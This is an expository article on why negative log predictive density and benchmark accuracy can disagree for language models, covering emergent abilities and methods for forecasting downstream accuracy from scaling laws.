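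The compute gap between the two models is much smaller when measured by accuracy than by NLPD. The masked diffusion model scored 40.9 percent at 10²⁰ FLOPs. The autoregressive model scored 40.5 percent at 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs and 41.8 percent at 6 × 10¹⁹, so it would match the diffusion model at roughly 4 × 10¹⁹. The diffusion model therefore needs 2 to 3 times as much compute to reach the same accuracy, compared with 12.8 times to reach the same NLPD. The autoregressive model that matches the diffusion model's NLPD, at about 8 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs, would score only about 37 percent. Two kinds of model with equal NLPD can differ by several points in accuracy, even with the same text and tokenizer and exact likelihoods.

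## Why can accuracy and NLPD disagree about the same predictions?

Accuracy and NLPD can disagree even about a single question. Suppose two models assign the following probabilities to the four options of a question.

| Model | Right answer | Wrong options | Most likely option | NLPD (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.20, 0.20, 0.20 | Right | 0.916 |
| B | 0.45 | 0.50, 0.025, 0.025 | Wrong | 0.799 |

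Model A gets the question right and Model B gets it wrong, but Model B has the lower NLPD. NLPD depends only on the probability of the right answer, which is 0.45 for Model B and 0.40 for Model A. Accuracy depends on whether any wrong option is more likely than the right one. Model B puts half of its probability on one wrong option, so it picks that option. Model A spreads the rest of its probability evenly over the wrong options, so the right answer is still the most likely.

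The disagreement also depends on how the software picks an answer. If it sampled from the four options instead of taking the most likely one, Model B would be right 45 percent of the time and Model A 40 percent, and the two measures would agree.

A model that picks the most probable of four options is right whenever it gives the right answer a probability above 0.5, which is an NLPD below 0.693 nats. It is wrong whenever that probability is below 0.25, an NLPD above 1.386, because the other three options then share more than 0.75 and at least one of them has more than 0.25. Between those values, either result is possible. In principle, one model could score 100 percent on a test with an average NLPD of 1.38 while another scored zero with an average of 0.70.

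### Wrong options and training compute

*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) examines how much wrong options matter in practice. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues scored five families of open models, with up to 13 billion parameters, on standard multiple-choice benchmarks. For each question, they calculated the rank correlation between the models' training compute and their scores. They started from the log probability of the right answer and converted it to accuracy one step at a time.

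On the harder part of ARC, the log probability of the right answer had a correlation above 0.75 with compute for about 90 percent of the questions. Dividing the probability of the right answer by the total probability of the listed options reduced the share of such questions to about 40 percent, and converting the result to accuracy reduced it further. Other benchmarks showed the same pattern.

Part of the last drop occurs because accuracy has only two values for each question. If only the largest tenth of the models answer a question correctly, the correlation is 0.52, even though progress on that question is perfectly consistent. The drop from 90 to 40 percent must have another cause, because the score at that step, the share of probability, is still continuous.

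Accuracy and NLPD can disagree because of the probability that models give to the wrong options. This probability usually rises with compute, as the probability of the right answer does, but the two do not rise at the same rate. Models that give the right answer the same probability can differ by many orders of magnitude in the probability they give to the wrong options. Averaging over many questions does not cancel these differences, because shifting probability between wrong options affects accuracy only when one of them is close to overtaking the right answer.

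### Confident errors and calibration

NLPD averages the negative log of the probability a model gives each right answer, so one right answer given a probability of 0.001 adds 6.9 nats to the total, about as much as 66 right answers given 0.9. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.9 on every question of a 100-question test. Its accuracy is 100 percent and its NLPD is 0.105. If it gave the right answer 0.001 on one question instead, its accuracy would fall to 99 percent, but its NLPD would rise by 65 percent, to 0.173.

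A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often its answers are right, so answers it gives a probability of 0.8 are right 80 percent of the time. The next table compares two models on 100 two-option questions. Each model's confidence is the same on every question.

| Model | Probability of the chosen option | Accuracy | NLPD (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| C, overconfident | 0.999 | 92% | 0.554 |
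| D, calibrated | 0.80 | 80% | 0.500 |
| C after recalibration | 0.92 | 92% | 0.279 |

Model C is right more often than Model D but has the higher NLPD. Nearly all of that NLPD comes from its eight confident errors. The last row shows Model C with its confidence lowered to match its accuracy, which halves its NLPD without changing any of its answers. A developer can do this by dividing the model's log probabilities by a constant, here about 2.8, and rescaling the resulting probabilities to sum to 1. This is the same operation as raising the sampling temperature, and it never changes which option is most likely.

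Model C is better for someone who only needs answers, but until it is recalibrated, Model D is better for someone who uses the stated probabilities to decide how far to trust an answer. Model C assigns probabilities near 1 to its answers and is wrong 8 percent of the time.

### Format, decision and rendering

Confidence is not the only part of NLPD that accuracy leaves out. Schaeffer and Koyejo split the negative log probability of a correct answer into three terms. Let x be the question, F the event that the response is one of the options in any wording, c* the correct option, and y* the exact text of the correct answer. Then

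$$-\ln p(y^*\mid x) = \underbrace{-\ln p(F\mid x)}_{\text{format}}\;\underbrace{-\ln p(c^*\mid F,x)}_{\text{decision}}\;\underbrace{-\ln p(y^*\mid c^*,F,x)}_{\text{rendering}}.$$

The format term is the negative log probability of answering with one of the options, the decision term is that of choosing the right one, and the rendering term is that of its exact wording.

In the earlier example, a model gave the correct answer a probability of 0.004 and the three wrong ones 0.003, 0.002 and 0.001. These sum to 0.01, so the format term is −ln 0.01, or 4.605 nats. The correct answer has 0.4 of that total, so the decision term is 0.916 nats. Each option has only one wording, so the rendering term is zero. The three terms add up to an NLPD of 5.521 nats. A model that gave every option ten times as much probability would choose the same answer, but its format term would be 2.303 nats and its NLPD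 3.219 nats.

The rendering term matters when several texts count as the same answer. In the earlier example, the model wrote the bare number "42" with probability 0.5 and other correct wordings with probability 0.4. If the remaining 0.1 goes to wrong numbers, the format term is zero, because every response is an answer. The decision term is −ln 0.9, or 0.105 nats, and the rendering term for "42" is −ln(0.5/0.9), or 0.588 nats. If the model instead wrote "The answer is 42" with probability 0.89 and "42" with probability 0.01, it would be right just as often, but the NLPD of "42" would rise from 0.693 to 4.605 nats.

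When the software compares only the listed options, accuracy depends only on which option the model gives the highest probability. It does not depend on the format term or the rest of the decision term. Models A and B gave all their probability to the four options, so the disagreement between accuracy and NLPD for these models comes entirely from the decision term.

Schaeffer and Koyejo also prove that no scoring rule can avoid this conflict, because none can both ignore wording and be strictly proper for exact text. Suppose two models give every outcome the same probability but word their answers differently. A score that depends only on outcomes gives both the same result. But if real text is worded the way the first model words it, a strictly proper score for exact text must give the first model a better score.

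### Which term changes between models?

Schaeffer and Koyejo measured the terms on 49 released models in two sets. The TokSuite set has 16 models with 14 tokenizers, each trained on 100 billion tokens. The TokEval set, from Clara Meister's collection, has 33 models with 24 tokenizers, all trained on the same documents. The models have roughly a billion parameters. Schaeffer and Koyejo evaluated each model twice on four multiple-choice benchmarks, including the graduate-level science questions of GPQA, once scoring the option letters and once scoring the answer text.

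The table shows how much of the difference between tokenizers in bits per byte on the correct answers is in the decision term. A value of 0.08 means that a tokenizer with 1 more bit per byte than another has, on average, a decision term 0.08 higher and a format term 0.92 higher.

| Benchmark | Answer text, TokSuite | Answer text, TokEval | Letters, TokSuite | Letters, TokEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
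| MMLU | 0.33 | 0.08 | −0.01 | 0.05 |
| ARC-Easy | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| HellaSwag | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| GPQA | 0.19 | 0.25 | −0.07 | 0.03 |

All sixteen values are below one half, so the format term accounts for most of the difference in every case. The decision term can still make up most of the total. With MMLU letters, it is 83 percent of the bits per byte in TokSuite and 75 percent in TokEval, but it hardly varies because every model is guessing.

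HellaSwag has the highest value, probably because people wrote its correct endings and an older language model wrote the wrong ones. Therefore, as a model gets better at predicting human writing, its negative log probability falls more for the correct endings than for the wrong ones. Consistent with this, the TokEval models chose the right ending 31 percent of the time without seeing the passage and 36 percent of the time with it, compared with 25 percent by chance.

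The decision term also tracked accuracy better than the whole NLPD of the answer did on two of the benchmarks. Across the 24 TokEval tokenizers, its rank correlation with accuracy on ARC-Easy answer text was −0.89, compared with −0.37 for the whole NLPD. On HellaSwag the figures were −0.94 and −0.81, but on MMLU they were almost the same, at −0.43 and −0.47.

These models differ mainly in their tokenizers, so the results do not show which term changes most as compute grows. The exact calculation also works only for multiple-choice questions, because nobody can add up the probabilities of every program that passes a test or every text that ends in the correct number.

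### Exact matches on long answers

For answers that a model writes out in full, accuracy can also rise much more abruptly than NLPD falls. Suppose a grader accepts only one answer, which is k tokens long, and the model gives each correct token a probability of p after the ones before it. Sampling produces the whole answer with probability p^k. The NLPD per token is −ln p, so

$$\text{exact-match accuracy} = p^k = e^{-k\,\times\,\mathrm{NLPD}}.$$

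| Probability per token | NLPD per token | Exact match, 5 tokens | Exact match, 20 tokens | Expected wrong tokens out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.223 | 33% | 1% | 4 |
| 0.90 | 0.105 | 59% | 12% | 2 |
| 0.95 | 0.051 | 77% | 36% | 1 |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 95% | 82% | 0.2 |

The first two steps down the table each roughly halve the NLPD, but accuracy on 20-token answers rises by 11 points in the first step and 24 in the second. The last column shows wrong tokens instead of failed answers, assuming that errors at different positions are independent, and it falls as smoothly as the NLPD.

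A small test makes the rise look even more sudden. A model with a true accuracy of 1.15 percent, the exact value in the first row, has a 31 percent chance of getting every question wrong on a 100-question test. It then appears to lack an ability that it has to a small degree.

Expected exact-match accuracy and NLPD can't disagree on a single question, because one is a function of the other, but they can disagree over several. Suppose two questions have 20-token answers. If a model gives each correct token a probability of 0.9 on both questions, its average NLPD is 0.105 per token and its expected accuracy is 12 percent. If the probability is 1 on one question and 0.81 on the other, the average NLPD is the same but the expected accuracy is 51 percent. At the same average NLPD, a model has higher exact-match accuracy if it is almost perfect on some questions, even if it does badly on others.

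Alpay and Alakkad (2026), in *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence*, calculate how far an all-or-nothing scoring rule delays apparent success. In their model, the error on one field of an answer falls as a power law in scale with exponent α. Requiring k fields to be right at once multiplies the scale needed to pass a given threshold by k^(1/α). With α = 0.5, an answer with four fields needs 16 times the scale of an answer with one. They also tested a set of current language models on a task of this kind. The exact-match score stayed near zero until a single system passed, while a score that gave partial credit rose smoothly.

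### Are emergent abilities an effect of the scoring rule?

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not, so that nobody can predict it by extrapolating from small models. If such abilities are common, a smooth scaling law for NLPD is little help in predicting what the next model will be able to do. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, finds that continuous scores smooth out some jumps but not others. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the suddenness as still contested.

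Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argue that the scoring rule creates the sudden jumps in accuracy as models grow. They tested four OpenAI models, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When answers were four or five digits long, exact-match accuracy stayed low for the smaller models and then jumped. They then rescored the same answers by edit distance, the number of tokens to insert, delete or replace to correct an answer, and this score improved smoothly with model size. When they generated more test questions, they found that even the smallest model's accuracy was above chance.

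They also examined BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks for language models. Over 92 percent of the emergent abilities that other researchers had claimed on it appeared under two scoring rules, exact match and multiple-choice accuracy. Google's LaMDA models had jumped in multiple-choice accuracy on some tasks, but the jumps disappeared when the researchers rescored those tasks with the Brier score. This score adds up, over all the options, the squared difference between the model's probability and the ideal one, which is 1 for the right answer and 0 for the others.

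Rescoring the same answers changes only the score, which shows that the scoring rule produced the jumps on the two arithmetic tasks. The evidence for BIG-Bench is weaker because the 92 percent depends partly on how many of its tasks use those two rules. Edit distance also measures something different from the ability in question, since an answer with three of four digits right earns partial credit even though the sum is wrong.

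Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, plotted task results against NLPD instead of model size. They trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, using the same tokenizer and the same mixture of English and Chinese text. On eight of twelve tasks, accuracy improved from the start as NLPD fell. On the other four, exam questions and school mathematics in English and Chinese, accuracy stayed at chance until NLPD fell to about 2.2, and then rose. This threshold was about the same for all model sizes.

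Du and colleagues rescored the two exam benchmarks, MMLU and C-Eval, with two continuous measures, the probability of the right option and the Brier score. The probability of the right option had the same threshold. The Brier score started to improve earlier, but they argue that this early improvement was not progress on the task. On four-option questions, a model that always gives "A" a probability of 1 has an average Brier score of 1.5, and one that gives each option 0.25 scores 0.75. Neither model's output depends on the question, and both are right 25 percent of the time, so the Brier score can fall from 1.5 to 0.75 through better calibration alone.

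They suspect that the same effect is hidden in the LaMDA results. They infer that the published Brier scores were averages over the options. If so, guessing would score between 0.16 and 0.25 on the four tasks in the figure, and only the largest LaMDA model did better. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, including all three people who wrote the 2023 paper, later found that the Brier score was no easier to predict from compute than the right answer's share of the probability.

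Du and colleagues make a similar objection to using the NLPD of the right option, which an earlier study had found to improve smoothly on almost all of BIG-Bench. In that study's data, the NLPD of the wrong options fell too, and the two separated only near the end of training. In the three-term split, this shared fall would mostly be a drop in the format term. A smooth fall in the right option's NLPD is therefore weak evidence that a model is gradually learning to choose that option.

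The evidence for a threshold is good on MMLU. With about 14,000 questions, the standard error at chance is only 0.4 points, so the flat stretch is unlikely to be noise. At the threshold, accuracy began to climb gradually. The two mathematics benchmarks use exact match, and Du and colleagues did not try a continuous score on them, so the p^k effect could explain those thresholds. The value of 2.2 applies only to their text and tokenizer. The results support the claim that some abilities show no measurable progress while NLPD falls, but not that they appear all at once.

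Nearly all of these curves show one training run per model size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained small models from 200 random starting points at each size. They trained the models on sums with up to 35 digits and tested them on 40 digits. At many sizes the runs formed two clusters, one that handled the longer sums and one that did not. As the models grew, the most common result jumped from failure to success, but the average accuracy and the share of successful runs mostly rose gradually.

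A single run per size can make such a gradual change look abrupt. Suppose failing runs score 5 percent and successful ones 90 percent, and the share of successes rises from 30 percent at one size to 60 percent at the next. Average accuracy rises from 30.5 to 56 percent. A researcher with one run at each size has a 42 percent chance of seeing accuracy jump from 5 to 90 percent, a 12 percent chance of seeing it fall from 90 to 5, and a 46 percent chance of seeing no change.

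The clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues used a continuous version of exact match, the highest NLPD of any token in the answer. This is evidence against the view that jumps come only from the scoring rule. The results also complicate the idea that an ability appears at a fixed size. One-layer networks never solved the longer sums, however wide they were, so some minimum capacity was necessary. But successful runs appeared suddenly at three layers, well below the size at which most runs succeeded.

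Zhao and colleagues ran a similar test on Qwen2.5 language models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. Training them from scratch many times was too expensive, so they replaced the last attention layer and the output layer with random values, 80 times for each setting. They then continued training on news text mixed with MMLU practice questions. When these questions made up 10 percent of the mixture, the smaller model's runs split into a cluster near zero accuracy and one at 25 percent or above. The NLPD of the MMLU answers also formed separate clusters, but the ordinary training loss did not. The larger model's runs all scored around 25 percent or higher.

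The runs near zero failed because they did not answer with one of the option letters, and guessing scores 25 percent. The clusters therefore differed mostly in answer format, not subject knowledge. Software that compares only the four letters would probably have scored both groups near 25 percent or slightly above. All 80 runs also started from the same pretrained weights in most layers, so they may vary less than runs trained from scratch. Developers can't afford dozens of full runs of their largest models, so a jump between two of those models could come from either scale or chance.

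## Within one family of models, does lower NLPD forecast higher accuracy?

Among models that share a training recipe and differ only in size or length of training, lower NLPD usually goes with higher accuracy. Forecasting a larger model's accuracy is harder, because it requires extending the trend beyond the models already trained. Some forecasts of average accuracy over many benchmarks have been within a few percent of the actual average. Forecasts for single benchmarks have ranged from nearly exact to useless, and they are especially poor when the small models still score at chance.

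### Two ways to get from compute to accuracy

The two-stage method, which *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) describes as the traditional approach, fits two curves to a set of small models. The first gives the NLPD as a function of training compute, or of the number of parameters N and training tokens D, often in Hoffmann's form. The second converts the NLPD, L, into accuracy, often with an S-shaped curve:

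$$\mathrm{Acc}(L) = b + \frac{a}{1+e^{-k(L-L_0)}}.$$

The developer calculates the planned model's NLPD from the first curve and puts it into the second. The NLPD can be for either ordinary text or the benchmark's correct answers.

The direct method skips NLPD and fits accuracy to compute. One version is

$$-\ln Q = \frac{A}{C^{\alpha}},$$

where Q is the accuracy and C the compute. Suppose α is 0.25 and a model has an accuracy of 6.25 percent. With 16 times the compute, −ln Q halves, so the accuracy rises to the square root of 0.0625, which is 25 percent. Three further 16-fold increases give 50, 71 and 84 percent, so the curve is S-shaped even though it has only two constants.

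The two-stage method can use more data because every checkpoint, a copy of the model saved during training, supplies another pair of NLPD and accuracy values for the second curve. But an error in the forecast NLPD carries over into the forecast accuracy.

### Averages over many benchmarks

Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Scale Reliably with Over-Training and on Downstream Tasks*, trained 104 models with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters on three collections of text: C4, RedPajama and RefinedWeb. They related the average error rate on 17 benchmarks to the NLPD on held-out C4 text:

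$$\mathrm{Err}(L) = \epsilon - k\,e^{-\gamma L}.$$

If ε and k are both 1, accuracy is e^(−γL), which is the exact-match formula from the previous section with γ as the answer length. Gadre and colleagues instead fitted ε, k and γ.

The forecasts for a 6.9-billion-parameter model came from a fit to six small models, the largest with 1.4 billion parameters. The 6.9-billion-parameter model took 20 times as much compute as all six together. The table shows the gap between the forecast and true error rates as a percentage of the true rate.

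| Training text | Average of 17 benchmarks | ARC-Easy | LAMBADA | OpenBookQA | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 0.14% | 29% | 15% | 17% | 80% |
| RedPajama | 0.05% | 5% | 14% | 8% | 26% |
| RefinedWeb | 2.94% | 26% | 17% | 2% | 82% |

The averages were far easier to forecast than single benchmarks, partly because errors in opposite directions cancel. If the forecasts for 17 benchmarks were each off by about 20 percent, independently, their average would be off by only about 5 percent. The HellaSwag misses also look larger because they are measured relative to the error rate. If the true error rate were 20 percent, an 80 percent miss would be 16 points of accuracy.

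The 0.05 percent prediction error is probably partly luck. When Gadre and colleagues left the 1.4-billion-parameter model out of the fit, the error for the RedPajama average grew to 10.64 percent. Forecasting NLPD took much less compute, since a fit without that model predicted the NLPD of both large target models to within 0.7 percent.

### Single benchmarks and a ladder of small models

Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, tried to forecast results on individual benchmarks. They trained a "ladder" of 16 models in four sizes, from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, with each size trained on 20, 40, 100 and 200 tokens per parameter. The targets were two models from the open OLMo 2 series, with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, trained on about 4 trillion and 5 trillion tokens respectively. Training the ladder took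 less than 1 percent of the compute used for the two targets combined.

For the first stage, they fitted Hoffmann's formula to the NLPD of each benchmark's correct answers, in bits per byte. For the second, they fitted an S-shaped curve to the accuracy and NLPD of about 1,400 checkpoints. They scored the text of each listed answer, as in the cloze format. Their fitted curves for MMLU are

$$L = \frac{38.07}{N^{0.23}} + \frac{100.09}{D^{0.24}} + 0.45, \qquad \mathrm{Acc} = 1 - \frac{0.74}{1+e^{-4.83(L-0.62)}}.$$

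The second curve runs from 26 percent at a very high NLPD, about what guessing among four options would score, to nearly 100 percent at a very low one. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the first curve gives

$$L = 0.208 + 0.095 + 0.45 = 0.753 \text{ bits per byte},$$

and the second converts this to an accuracy of 51.5 percent. The model's true accuracy was about 49 percent. Bhagia and colleagues' own forecast was within 0.6 points of it. Most of the difference between the two forecasts probably comes from rounding in the published constants, since changing the exponent 0.23 by 0.005 moves the result by about 2 points.

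Across eight benchmarks, the forecasts were off by an average of 3.8 points for the smaller target and 4.2 for the larger. They were within about 2 points on MMLU, HellaSwag, PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) and Social IQa (social situations), but about 10 points off on ARC-Challenge, the harder part of ARC.

The NLPD of C4 web text was sometimes a better intermediate score than the NLPD of the correct answers. Using it lowered the average miss to 2.2 points for the smaller target and 3.2 for the larger. Most of the improvement came from the two parts of ARC, and the forecasts got worse on MMLU, HellaSwag, Social IQa and CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge. OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, has only 500 questions, so its accuracy is also noisy.

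### How errors compound

Bhagia and colleagues also tested the stages separately. They compared the forecast NLPD with the true NLPD, then put the true NLPD into the second curve to see how well that curve predicted accuracy. The table gives the relative errors for the 7-billion-parameter model.

| Benchmark | Forecast NLPD | Accuracy from the true NLPD | Accuracy from the forecast NLPD |
|---|---|---|---|
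| HellaSwag | 0.3% | 1.1% | 1.4% |
| MMLU | 1.3% | 0.3% | 1.3% |
| CommonsenseQA | 11.7% | 1.0% | 4.2% |
| OpenBookQA | 1.3% | 8.2% | 10.6% |
| ARC-Challenge | 7.0% | 7.6% | 16.9% |

On ARC-Challenge, the errors from the two stages added up. The first curve predicted too high an NLPD, and the second predicted too low an accuracy even from the true NLPD. The final forecast was 10.4 points too low, with about 4.7 of those points due to the second curve alone.

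The slope of the second curve determines how much an error in NLPD matters. At its steepest point, the fitted curve for HellaSwag turns an error of 0.01 bits per byte into 2.3 points of accuracy. For CommonsenseQA the figure is only 0.5 points, which is why an error of 11.7 percent in the NLPD did so little damage there. To first order, the combined error is

$$\Delta\mathrm{Acc} \approx \frac{d\,\mathrm{Acc}}{dL}\,\Delta L + \Delta_{\text{link}},$$

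where ΔL is the error in the forecast NLPD and Δ_link is the error of the second curve at the true NLPD. Errors in opposite directions can cancel, but a developer cannot rely on that.

A score that is closer to accuracy can make the forecast more sensitive to small errors in the first stage. Bhagia and colleagues also tried a score based on the correct answer's share of the probability on the listed options. When they used the true value of each score instead of a forecast, this one predicted accuracy better than the NLPD of the correct answer. But it varies so little that on PIQA, a drop from 0.69 to 0.65 nats corresponded to a rise in accuracy from chance to 83 percent. Full forecasts based on this score were worse on average than those based on the NLPD of the correct answer.

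### Forecasting accuracy directly

Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, argue for forecasting accuracy without NLPD. They ran 130 training experiments, with models of up to 17 billion parameters trained on up to 350 billion tokens, and tested the models on twelve benchmarks. With the number of tokens per parameter held at 20, they relate accuracy Q directly to training compute C by the law −ln Q = A/C^α.

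On multiple-choice tests, Q is accuracy corrected for guessing, so 55 percent on a four-option test counts as 40 percent. The law has no irreducible term because Krajewski and colleagues assume that a perfect model would get every question right. They offer a variant for benchmarks with wrong labels.

They first checked whether NLPD and similar scores are related to accuracy. S-shaped curves fitted the relation with an R² above 0.95 for most scores, and the choice of score made little difference. They then fitted each forecasting method to runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOPs and tested it on runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute.

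| Method | Mean relative error on larger runs | Mean absolute error | R² on the fitted runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, power law | 2.0% | 1.5 points | 0.986 |
| Direct, power law with a bend | 2.7% | 2.0 points | 0.993 |
| Two-stage, S-shaped second curve | 6.4% | 4.7 points | 0.974 |
| Two-stage, straight second line | 6.7% | 4.4 points | 0.943 |

Krajewski and colleagues attribute the difference to compounding errors. These errors can occur even when the R² between NLPD and accuracy is high. Within one family, both scores improve with compute, so they are almost bound to be correlated, and the R² describes only the range that the trained models cover. A forecast beyond that range depends on how far both curves continue to hold.

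Compounding may not be the whole explanation, since the two-stage methods also fitted the small runs slightly less well on average. Krajewski and colleagues describe the errors as averages over all benchmarks, but the figures for the two direct methods match the averages over just five multiple-choice tests: the two parts of ARC, SciQ, PIQA and HellaSwag. Over all twelve benchmarks, the direct power law's mean relative error was 4.7 percent. Its error was 9.7 percent on GSM8K, the school mathematics test, and 13.4 percent on LBPP, a programming test.

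A direct fit worked worse for Bhagia and colleagues, whose average error rose above 30 points when they merged their two curves into one formula for accuracy. But they had to fit seven constants to only the 16 finished ladder models, whereas Krajewski and colleagues fitted two constants to runs at dozens of compute budgets. Bhagia and colleagues also extrapolated much further, to two targets with roughly 80 and 200 times the compute of their largest ladder model. Krajewski and colleagues' result is therefore good evidence for a simple direct law over short extrapolations, given many training runs, but it does not settle which method works better at 100 times the compute.

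### Pass@k and the likelihood of reference solutions

Multiple-choice tests suit the two-stage method because the NLPD of the correct answer is easy to define. For tasks with free-form answers, researchers can measure the probability a model gives to a reference solution, although many other solutions would also pass. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, compared three scaling laws for such tasks, using checkpoints of eight Pythia models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. They sampled answers to 128 problems each from GSM8K and MATH, and estimated pass@k for values of k up to 10,000.

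All three laws predict −ln(pass@k), each from a different input:

$$E_0 + \frac{C_0}{C^{\alpha}}, \qquad \mathcal{E}_0 + \frac{N_0}{N^{\beta}} + \frac{D_0}{D^{\gamma}}, \qquad \xi_0 + K_0\,(-\ln G)^{\kappa}.$$

The first law takes compute C as its input, the second takes parameters N and tokens D, and the third takes G. G is the probability the model gives to the reference solution, averaged over the problems. All the other constants vary with k. −ln G is similar to the solutions' NLPD, but it takes the average before the logarithm, so it depends mostly on the problems with the most probable solutions.

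To test the laws, Schaeffer and colleagues fitted them to checkpoints trained with less compute and predicted the result of the checkpoint trained with the most, about 2 × 10²² FLOPs. They repeated this with different limits on the compute of the checkpoints in the fit. The constants of the law based on compute and the law based on parameters and tokens settled only when the fit included checkpoints within 1.5 to 2.5 orders of magnitude of the target. The constants of the likelihood law were stable over about five orders of magnitude.

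This stability did not improve the forecasts. All three laws predicted the target about equally well, with the compute law slightly worse at small k and the likelihood law slightly worse at large k. At k = 1 and k = 100, the compute law's error levelled off at about 10 percent of −ln(pass@k). The law based on parameters and tokens fitted the lower-compute checkpoints more closely than the compute law, but was hardly better at predicting the target.

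The likelihood law also cannot forecast a new model's accuracy by itself, because its input is the probability that model assigns to the reference solutions, which nobody knows before training it. A developer planning a new run would need another curve to predict that probability from compute, and would face the compounding problem again. The law is more useful for estimating an existing model's pass@k without sampling thousands of answers.

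The fitted constants also depend on k, the number of attempts. On GSM8K, the compute law's irreducible term peaked at about 2 and fell to zero by about 100 attempts. A value of 2 would cap the pass rate at e⁻², or 14 percent, at any amount of compute. Much stronger models solve far more of GSM8K than that, so the term describes only the range of the Pythia checkpoints and is not a real limit.

### One curve for different ways of training

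The forecasts so far vary only the amount of compute or how it is divided between parameters and tokens. Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, also varied how they used a limited amount of text. They trained models with 14 million to 600 million parameters on 30 million to 30 billion fresh tokens, using the tokens once, repeating them, or adding paraphrases written by another model. They replaced D in Hoffmann's formula with an effective number of tokens, D + ηD′, where D′ is the number of repeated or paraphrased tokens and η is the value of each one relative to a fresh token. If η is 0.5, a model learns as much from 1 billion fresh tokens and 1 billion repeated tokens as from 1.5 billion fresh tokens.

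Qin and colleagues then plotted benchmark results against the NLPD of held-out text, in bits per byte. Average accuracy on five benchmarks, including HellaSwag, LAMBADA and OpenBookQA, fell on a single curve for every model size and every way of using the text. Two models with equal NLPD had about the same average accuracy, even if one had trained on fresh text and the other on paraphrases. The researchers conclude that NLPD is enough to predict benchmark performance in their setting.

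The evidence is strongest for the average, because errors cancel in it as they did for Gadre and colleagues. The models scored near chance on GSM8K, HumanEval and TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, so Qin and colleagues plotted the bits per byte of the reference answers instead. Those points also formed one curve, but one likelihood predicting another is weaker evidence about accuracy. All the models also shared an architecture and a source of fresh text.

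*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) calls a broader version of this pattern the "perplexity-capability correspondence". It cites a 2025 study by Mayilvahanan and colleagues in which NLPD corresponded to capability across changes in scale, architecture and even tokenizer, as long as the training data stayed the same. Min's DiLoCo model, which did better on HellaSwag despite a higher NLPD, is a counterexample to the strictest version.

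### Benchmarks without a regular trend

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined the models that Gadre and colleagues had trained, this time on all 46 benchmarks. They plotted accuracy against NLPD for each benchmark and sorted the curves into six types. Only 18 benchmarks, or 39 percent, improved predictably as NLPD fell. The other 28 were of these types:

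- inverse, with accuracy falling as NLPD improved
- nonmonotonic, with accuracy rising in some places and falling in others
- noisy, with accuracy rising but scattered widely around the trend
- trendless, with accuracy flat or too noisy to show a direction
- breakthrough, with accuracy flat at first and then rising abruptly to a plateau.

Lourie and colleagues defined these types informally and judged the curves by eye, so another team might count somewhat more or fewer than 18. They did not test forecasts of a larger model, but they found that many benchmarks lack the regular curve needed for such a forecast.

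The relationship between NLPD and accuracy also depended on the held-out text. On HellaSwag, models trained on C4 and on RedPajama followed the same curve when Lourie and colleagues measured NLPD on C4 text. When they measured it on computer code, the C4 models appeared much more accurate at a given NLPD. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in a conversation, the RedPajama models looked better with C4 text and the C4 models with code. These comparisons are between models with different training data, so they do not contradict a single curve within one family, but they show that a curve fitted to one family can mislead when a developer applies it to another.

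The relationship between NLPD and accuracy was sometimes irregular even within a family. Lourie and colleagues compared Gadre and colleagues' results with those of a second project that had also trained models on C4. As NLPD fell, accuracy on CommonsenseQA rose and fell in the first project but improved steadily in the second. The two projects had used different model designs and prompts, and the first had offered fewer answer choices. Accuracy on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed a trend in the first project but not in the second, whose models covered too narrow a range of NLPD to reveal one.

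Other researchers have tried to forecast accuracy from more detailed information than a single average NLPD. *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026) predicts accuracy from NLPDs on more than 200 held-out datasets. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a neural network that forecasts a model's accuracy from the model's probabilities on individual tokens and its earlier benchmark scores.

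### Averaging and chance-level models

The favourable and unfavourable studies disagree less than their titles suggest, because they include different benchmarks and models. Gadre and colleagues forecast average accuracy over 17 benchmarks, choosing those on which at least one of their models with 154 million parameters scored 10 points above chance. Krajewski and colleagues fitted their law only to runs at least 5 points above chance, and warn that their forecasts become reliable only above a certain amount of compute, which varies by benchmark. Lourie and colleagues kept the benchmarks on which small models fail and examined each one separately.

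Chance-level results do not explain every irregularity. CommonsenseQA was among Gadre and colleagues' 17 benchmarks, yet Lourie and colleagues classified its curve as nonmonotonic. An average across benchmarks can hide such irregularities. This matters if a developer needs to know whether the next model will have a particular skill, but not if they want an overall measure of progress.

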